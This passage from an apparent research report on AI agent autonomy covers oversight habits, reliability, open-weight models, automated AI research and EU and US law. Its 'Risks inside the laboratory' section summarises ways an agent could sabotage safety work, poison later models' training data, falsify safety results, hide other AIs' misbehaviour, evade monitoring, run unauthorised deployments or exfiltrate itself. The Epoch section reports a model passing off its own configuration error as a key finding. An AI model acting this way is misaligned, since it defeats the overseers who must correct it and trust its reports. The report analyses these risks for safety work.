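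Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even so, if irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. But they probably cluster in certain jobs, so some agents take many and others none.

These figures come from one company, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Programmers can test an agent's work before using it, which is harder in law or medicine. Claude also classified the calls. When the researchers checked, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was, so 73% is an upper bound on the share with human involvement. Some of the calls were probably tests or simulations.

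The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. It covers people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Outsiders can do little to check the results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few labs hold most data on real use. In a pilot, the company let three outside groups design their own studies but collected the data itself.

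### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". For example, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, whereas even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted around 42 minutes.

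Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures measure different things. Five hours is how long a person would need, and a fast agent might do the same job in 42 minutes. A sensible user also wouldn't leave an agent alone with an important job that it fails half the time, so justified caution explains part of any gap.

Better evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly. If better models had been the only cause, turn length should have jumped when each new model came out. The smooth growth suggests that users were giving existing models more autonomy as they came to trust them. Capability probably mattered too, since interventions among Anthropic's own staff fell while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

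An overhang lets autonomy grow even if technical progress stops, so it matters to whether fully autonomous AI will appear. Users can close the gap through habit, and a company can close much of it by changing a default setting.

### Less oversight, or a different kind?

Anthropic does not think experienced users have given up oversight. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which would explain why they both approve more actions in advance and interrupt more often. Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

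Research on how people work with agents gives this view some support. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which observed experienced developers on their own coding tasks, describes their use of agents as a form of supervisory control. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, draws on a field of safety science in which researchers have argued since the 1980s that automation changes people's work and doesn't simply reduce it.

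The same numbers are also compatible with weakening oversight. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions, and a prompt from an expert to about twelve. If turns by new and experienced users differ in the same way, new users, who interrupt 5% of turns, interrupt once per 100 actions, and experienced users, who interrupt 9%, do so once per 133. Experienced users would then interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. This calculation is rough because expertise at a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code.

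People also interrupt mostly to steer the agent. In the February study, 32% of interruptions were to provide missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Dangerous actions were not among the five most common reasons.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by planting known mistakes in long sessions and counting how many of those mistakes users stop before they cause damage. If oversight has only changed form, experienced users who watch should catch at least as many as beginners who approve each step. Researchers could also measure what share of an agent's running time someone is watching it, and whether people read the logs afterwards.

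### When approval stops working

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

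The testers worked in a special environment with nothing of their own at stake, so real users may be more careful. But approval seems to have become routine for real users too. They approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. The decline during a session is stronger evidence, because the dangerous commands did not become harder to recognise.

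The experiment tested only approval, not watching, so it cannot show whether experienced users compensate by intervening later. Users remained critical of larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposed. That fits the June study, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A person who controls the plan can still miss a harmful step when it is carried out.

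Anthropic responded by handing approval of individual actions to another AI system. It introduced this "auto mode" as an option in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions from 14 August. In October it announced an extension of auto mode to most of its apps. The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

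Neither explanation fully fits this outcome. Checks on individual actions may have become more reliable even as people stopped doing them. The outcome also shows how a gradual habit can lead to a deliberate decision. Users paid so little attention that their approval became nearly worthless, which gave Anthropic a safety argument for no longer asking for it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer unsupervised runs, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

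*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers using several companies' agents, found similar habits. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, the share was 61%. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

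Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to check the agents' actions less, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. These results suggest that oversight is weakening, although 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported, so they may not match what developers actually do.

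Wu and colleagues also found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. A company's average level of supervision is therefore a poor predictor of how much autonomy its least careful employee allows.

### Too much output to read

Even conscientious supervisors don't have time to check everything their agents do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. An employee who did nothing but supervise would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, which would leave about three minutes. Even non-technical staff would need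 half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Employees responded by building tools to monitor agents, and the share of their work that went into managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. This is evidence that supervision can change form instead of disappearing. The Korean summary also reports that engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code. That is reassuring about quality, but it could also mean that nobody looked closely enough to find the faults.

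In interactive sessions, agents also spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person, so an agent that never had to wait could finish in a fifth of the time. That gives an employer a reason to remove the questions agents still ask, although Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

These measurements leave out much of the least supervised work. The June study excluded non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, notes that the six-to-one ratio also omits agents that run entirely by themselves. When both kinds of agents are counted, their hours at Anthropic had already overtaken human hours in March.

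### Taking control back

Handing over control gradually leaves the off-switch in place, so users can reverse it, and some organisations have become more cautious. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reported in June that agent use had risen sharply in a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology professionals, but most organisations still limited agents' autonomy. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among companies using autonomous agents, the proportion that allowed some changes to live systems without human review, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

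The fall of 19 points in one month may partly reflect who answered, but it suggests that companies do not always give AI more autonomy as they gain experience. Bringing back human review would restore supervision only if the reviewers paid more attention than the Claude Code users who approved 97% of requests.

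## Reliability, cost, computing power and automated AI research

An agent that works without supervision has to find and fix its own mistakes. Today's agents often fail to do this, which is one reason companies still put people in charge of them. Better models make full autonomy more feasible, and they also give groups a reason to choose it, because supervision starts to look like a waste of money.

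### How errors compound

Take a task with n steps, in which each step goes right with probability p and a single mistake spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is:

P(success) = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, but at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. That gain of less than one percentage point also raises the length of task it has an even chance of finishing from about 69 steps to about 693. An agent can therefore seem useless for long jobs and become good at them after one or two new releases.

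The formula assumes that nobody can undo a mistake. But a coding agent that mistypes a command usually gets an error message and can try again. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance that a step does lasting damage falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r), and the formula becomes:

P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

| Share of mistakes repaired | 99% per step, 100 steps | 99.9% per step, 100 steps | 99.9% per step, 1,000 steps |
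|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% | 37% |
| Half | 61% | 95% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.9% | 99% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes is as reliable as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. Developers can therefore make an agent more reliable by adding automatic tests, without changing the model.

Some mistakes are hard to notice or undo. A price that is 10% too low is harder to spot than a crashed program, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent to a customer. A model that checks its own work may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake.

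On the other hand, an agent can make mistakes in many jobs and still carry on. Luna, the agent in charge of the San Francisco shop, lost track of its own attendance policy but kept running the shop. Success in such a job depends on how often the agent makes a ruinous mistake, such as emptying the company account. If an agent takes 100 actions a day and each has a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the business, it has a 3% chance of getting through a year. If the risk per action is one in a million, the chance is 96%.

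### How long a task agents can finish

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with nearly five hours for Opus 4.5.

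If an agent with a 12-hour horizon were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, it would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of just under two hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. Mozilla estimates that the horizons of closed models double every 5.5 months. At that rate, the length of task an agent could complete 99% of the time would grow from ten minutes to 100 in about a year and a half.

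People also fail more often on longer tasks. A contributor to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that models' success rates used to fall faster than people's as tasks got longer, but that this difference had basically disappeared by Claude Opus 4.5.

Leading models have since moved well beyond Opus 4.6, and METR's method is reaching its limits. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. If an agent completes nearly every task, a curve fitted to its results cannot show where the agent starts to fail.

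### Consistency

A single success also does not show that an agent will succeed every time. For example, a model might answer 95% of a set of questions correctly on a single try, but only 80% of them correctly on every one of many tries.

The model must then average 75% accuracy on the other 20% of the questions. Trying again would often produce a correct answer, but an unsupervised agent also has to recognise which answer is correct.

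Agents that operate a computer for a user are not yet reliable even on a single try. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes a task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### Real work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Graders applied the standards they would use for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the graders' criteria on average.

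Hong and colleagues say that all the outputs would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted them, and that the models may have met mostly the easier criteria. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This kind of error is especially hard for an agent to repair because it has mistaken the error for a result.

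The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings.

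If the two rounds are comparable, the best average rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, while the number of fully acceptable tasks stayed at zero. The zero is partly due to the test's design, which drops tasks AI has mastered and so will keep showing failure on the rest. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

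Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes a similar unevenness. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, under a definition limited to intellectual work on a computer, and thinks its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts. That helps users, but mistakes of judgement are harder to catch automatically.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's and count a project as automated if the agent's is at least as good. Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, reports 94.4% agreement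 between them.

The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). The second figure may already be too low, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after July. Even a very high score would not prove that agents can replace freelancers, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much professional work consists of finding out what the client wants (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

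### When an unreliable agent is worth using

An agent can be useful long before anyone should leave it alone. The average project in the Remote Labor Index is worth $600. Suppose a client first gives each project to an agent, which costs $5, then pays a person $60 to check the result, and hires a freelancer for $600 if the work is not good enough. If the agent succeeds with probability s, the average cost is:

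$65 + (1 − s) × $600

At the 2025 success rate of 2.5%, this comes to $650, so the client would save money by hiring the freelancer immediately. At 16.1%, it comes to $568, slightly cheaper than the freelancer. The success rate passed the break-even point of about 11% between the two measurements.

The price of the model hardly matters in this example. Making the agent free would save only $5 a project, while raising its success rate to 50% would save about $200. Low reliability keeps a person in the process to check the results. At a 99% success rate, the average cost falls to $71, and that person's check is the largest expense at $60. Dropping the check would then save money unless a bad result cost the client more than about $6,600.

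Falling prices matter more for agents that work in large numbers or run all day. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. A related Epoch estimate gives an upper bound of nearly two billion on the number of agents that could soon exist, assuming they use cheap models.

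### Who can train a leading model

Training a model costs much more than running it. The largest training runs use enormous numbers of specialised chips, and *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites outside estimates that these runs usually last three to four months. Only companies and states that can buy those chips, power them and keep them working together can train a leading model from scratch. This limits the number of groups, n, in the "at least one" formula.

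The need for so much computing power also makes those groups easier to find, because a data center of that size is hard to hide. It also gives governments that control the chip supply some influence over who can join them.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers get some through. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. The same newsletter reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, so foreign governments may be able to restrict its access to chips further.

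Chip restrictions have not kept Chinese companies far behind. The best open-weight model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. A chip shortage may limit how many models a company can train, how large they are and how many customers it can serve, but still leave it no more than a few months behind the leading companies.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

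A group that cannot train a leading model can download an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

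Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months on METR's task lengths, which means the leading closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. In cybersecurity, the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

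The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models trailed closed models by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

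If the lag stays roughly the same, then on any of these measures, anyone with the right hardware will be able to run a model as capable as today's leading public ones within a year. A developer that withdraws a customer's access can stop a dangerous use only until an open-weight model catches up.

The hardware to run a large model is still expensive, but far more groups can afford it than can afford a training run. Raschka's model gallery lists Amazon Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 1,100 gigabytes of memory, or fourteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. A university, a medium-sized company or a criminal group could rent that many. Running a model this way also avoids the developer's monitoring, which matters most to groups that want an agent nobody else can switch off.

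A handful of groups can train a leading model, while thousands could run an open-weight model that is a few months behind. Whether the larger number matters depends on how reliable a model must be to work unsupervised. If a task needs the best current model, most groups have to wait only a few months. If it needs a level of judgement that no model has reached, every group has to wait.

### The feedback loop in AI research

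Automated AI research could weaken all of these barriers by producing models that make fewer mistakes and more efficient algorithms that let a smaller group train a given model. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which a more capable AI does more research, which increases total research effort and produces a still more capable AI. Davidson holds computing power fixed to examine whether software improvements alone could make progress accelerate.

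The answer depends on how much of each improvement returns through the loop. Suppose an improvement of one unit leads to a further improvement of g units, which leads to another g², and so on. If g is below 1, the total is:

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

The loop doubles the original gain if g is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something outside the loop stops it. A weakness at any stage lowers g. For example, better models might do much more research work, but total research effort might barely grow because every experiment still has to wait for a free chip.

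#### Evidence that it has started

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, on average, so lower is better. It was measured after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the figures for METR.

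The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss would fall by 0.12 in nine months, more than it would in five years at the earlier rate. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss usually takes a larger increase in computing power than the last.

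The acceleration is consistent with automated research, but gw offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and use the computing power it had acquired in the meantime. OpenAI president Greg Brockman's description of a model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition supports this account.

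Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Broader measures of capability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the difference, which is that models vary in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning. If that is right, a large improvement in prediction may not produce an equally large improvement in finished work.

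Evidence from Anthropic has met a similar objection. In early November, METR assessed how much AI had sped up the company's research. Davidson concluded that the assessment, taken at face value, showed a much larger speedup than expected, and that full automation of AI research was closer than it had seemed.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that has continued since that year, questions this reading. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic's progress doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration could be the same change arriving later. Coding agents can't explain OpenAI's acceleration, because in 2024 they were not yet good enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026)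 also attributes the acceleration it found on three of four measures to reasoning models.

Both explanations could be partly right, since AI may have helped researchers solve the problems that had held them back. More time should help to separate the causes, because gains from catching up end once a company has caught up, while a strong feedback loop would keep producing new ones. A few more quarters of fast progress without a large increase in computing power would be hard to explain as catching up.

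Direct tests of research ability also have problems. Clark regards KernelBench-Mega, in which models write the small programs (kernels) that make a chip calculate efficiently, as a meaningful sign of how well AI can build AI. But METR (2026) warned in July that most such benchmarks either have no human score or compare agents only with people who had 8 or 40 hours. Success on textbook problems also may not carry over to algorithms that experts have spent years improving.

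Studies that compare researchers with and without AI help would be better, but METR says that estimating the effect accurately this way is very difficult. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough for a large acceleration. The models have improved since. Latent Space reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted. An intern can do a lot of work, but someone else still chooses the projects and checks the results.

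#### What could slow the loop

**Experiments take time.** If training runs take up half of a project's time and don't get faster, an AI that does the rest instantly only doubles the project's speed. If the runs take up a tenth of the time, the project can become at most ten times faster. AI researchers can sometimes design smaller experiments or predict a result without running one, but a new method may behave differently in a large model, so someone eventually has to test it at full size.

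A company can run better software on all its machines immediately, but getting more chips requires factories, power and construction. Thousands of automated researchers would also need chips to run on, and would compete with their own experiments for computing power. This probably favours the companies that already have the most chips. Automated research could therefore lower the cost of a given capability for everyone and still reduce the number of groups building the most advanced systems.

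**Research needs judgement.** In the Epoch test, models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding, and worse at turning research directions into experiments that someone could run. Agents can quickly try and discard many bad ideas when a computer can score each result within minutes. This works for making kernels faster, but much less well for predicting whether a model will remain safe after months of unsupervised work, where a wrong answer can look right for a long time.

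None of these limits requires a person to approve each step. A laboratory could automate its research just because agents cost less than staff. It would then have a fully autonomous system inside the company, even if research did not become much faster and the feedback loop turned out to be weak.

### Risks inside the laboratory

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government to describe what could go wrong. It separates the risks of handing research to AI from the risks of very fast progress, because either could occur without the other.

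The risks of handing over research become serious by the time AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering. The paper proposes a practical test, which is whether the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. A leading company could plausibly meet this test, since agents at Anthropic were working more hours than employees by March 2026. However, an hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an employee's.

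At that point, an agent with harmful goals could sabotage safety work in order to hide them. Clymer and colleagues describe several ways:

- It could put dangerous knowledge or goals into the training data of later models.
- It could falsify the results of safety experiments, or insert bugs that delay them.
- It could fail to report bad behaviour when the company uses it to monitor or grade other AI systems.

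An agent could also create an unauthorised deployment on the company's own computers. It might take chips assigned to an experiment and use them to study how to evade monitoring, or alter the servers so that staff no longer know which programs are running. A dishonest employee could use agents for the same purposes. This route to full autonomy requires no decision by the company, and the agent would not have to earn money, because the company would already be paying for the chips.

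Clymer and colleagues say the risks of fast progress begin when agents can improve themselves, or other AI systems, to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people of ordinary technical skill. "Catastrophic" here means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They stress that agents may never reach this point. They also require that the improvement need little computing power, which they define as less than 100 times what leading developers use for training. This limit is so generous that a system could meet it and still need more chips than any small group could obtain, so computing power could remain a barrier.

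Fast progress would cause safety measures and laws to fall behind the models, a problem the paper calls adaptation lag. When the paper appeared, the American and British government institutes assessed models only before public release and could not track those in use inside a company. If a laboratory improved its internal models for six months without releasing any, officials could learn of a dangerous capability half a year late.

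Automated AI research would also make leaks more harmful. A thief could use a stolen automated researcher to build better models without hiring skilled people, whereas an ordinary stolen model stays as capable as it was when it was taken. An agent might also copy itself out of the company, acquire computing power and keep improving, becoming dangerous only months or years later. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of AI can also strengthen defences and make power less concentrated, but they recommend caution until society has shown that it can withstand such attacks.

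In response, they ask developers to understand how their systems are trained and tested, detect agents that misuse computing power, tell governments quickly about catastrophic risks, and protect their software against theft by people or AI. Security against the most capable attackers would take years. In 2025 they estimated that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started then would not be ready before 2027.

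## Law, liability and public opposition as barriers

Laws can discourage a group from running AI unsupervised through the threat of fines, and liability can do so through the threat of having to compensate victims. Public opposition can drive away a company's customers or push a government to pass a law. All three depend on finding somebody to fine, sue or boycott.

### The European duty of human oversight

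The most direct legal barrier is in the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. Under the European Union's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it during use. Those people must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
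- interpret its output correctly;
- override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop can be enough. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt.

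A high-risk system that nobody could monitor or stop would clearly break this rule. The case is harder when an overseer has stopped paying attention but could still intervene. The Claude Code testers who let most of the dangerous commands through, for example, could have refused every one. The Act also requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, but a regulator would struggle to prove that those people no longer read what they approve.

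The duty covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. They also include systems intended for a listed use in one of eight areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

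Autonomy is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so an agent could run alone for a year without becoming high-risk. If Andon Market were in Paris, its agent could price candles and order seafood without falling under Article 14, which requires human oversight. The article would apply once the lab intended the agent to hire staff or assess whether to dismiss them.

The draft guidelines close some obvious loopholes. A company cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer or splitting one decision among several agents. If it advertises an agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk. A customer who adapts an ordinary agent for recruitment can take on the provider's duties. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

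DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers called for stronger testing and oversight of deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. This would make autonomy itself a reason for stricter rules.

#### The postponement

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products and safety components.

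Systems already on the market on those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This gives companies a reason to release autonomous systems before those dates. How long the exemption lasts will depend partly on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

#### Whom the Act misses

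The EU AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market (amended text, Osborne Clarke, 2026). But it excludes military and national security uses, and it exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from deployers' duties. A laboratory in San Francisco that runs agents only for its own research is also not putting a system on the EU market. The oversight duty therefore leaves out armies, hobbyists and much automated AI research, where some of the strongest motives for autonomy are found.

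Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to demand access to these models, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These powers can expose a dangerous model, but they do not require a person to supervise what customers do with it.

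### The United States and China

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. States have passed their own laws, such as California's SB 53 (2025), which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A developer can comply with SB 53 and still sell an agent that works without supervision.

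China's main rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, require providers of services offered to the public that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a factory or laboratory can use an agent internally without complying with them. The Chinese government can pressure its domestic companies more easily than the American government can pressure its own, but these rules mainly concern content and give Chinese officials little reason to object to autonomy.

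An ordinary business in any of the three jurisdictions can therefore let an agent run its purchasing or marketing on its own, as long as the agent breaks no other law. The lack of a rule against this is currently a bigger problem than the difficulty of catching violators would be.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

Even without a special rule on autonomy, a court can make a company pay for harm its agent causes, whether or not anyone was supervising the agent, so the company has to consider that risk in advance.

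Courts have so far looked for a person or company to hold responsible when an AI causes harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misled about a discount. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in Florida, where a federal judge refused to dismiss a product liability claim against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The ruling let the claim proceed but did not decide whether the developers were liable. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously.

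These rulings and laws should deter a company that victims can find. Suppose a wealthy company earns an extra $200,000 a year by leaving an agent unsupervised, with a 5% yearly chance of causing $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, so a company certain to pay for it should keep the supervision. If victims have only a 25% chance of tracing the company and winning, its expected liability falls to $125,000 and removing supervision becomes profitable. In this example, liability deters the company only if that chance is above 40%.

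#### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would make liability deter poorer companies too. At a 5% risk, a start-up with only $1 million to lose has an expected loss of $50,000. If the law made it buy $10 million of cover, a fair premium would be at least $500,000 a year. The start-up would have to pay this before any accident, so it could not avoid the expense by going bankrupt afterwards. Most countries require car insurance, but none of the main AI jurisdictions has a general insurance requirement for agents.

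Some insurers are instead withdrawing cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that would remove cover for almost any use of AI from policies that protect directors and professionals.

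An insurance exclusion makes a wealthy company more cautious because it has to bear the loss itself. It does little to deter a start-up that could not pay anyway, unless customers require proof of insurance before signing a contract. Without compulsory insurance, exclusions may discourage the companies best able to compensate victims and leave the market to companies that cannot.

#### Agents with no traceable owner

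A self-sovereign agent breaks this scheme in two ways. First, nobody may know who launched it if the founder used an anonymous wallet and hosts that did not check identities. Second, even if the founder is publicly known, Qu and colleagues point out that the agent may change its strategies and create copies until its behaviour no longer resembles the original design. A court may then be unable to connect the harm to anything the founder did.

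Strict liability would help with the second problem because it requires no proof of carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. But it exempts free and open-source software released outside commercial activity, which is how a hobbyist would probably release an agent.

### Legal personality for agents

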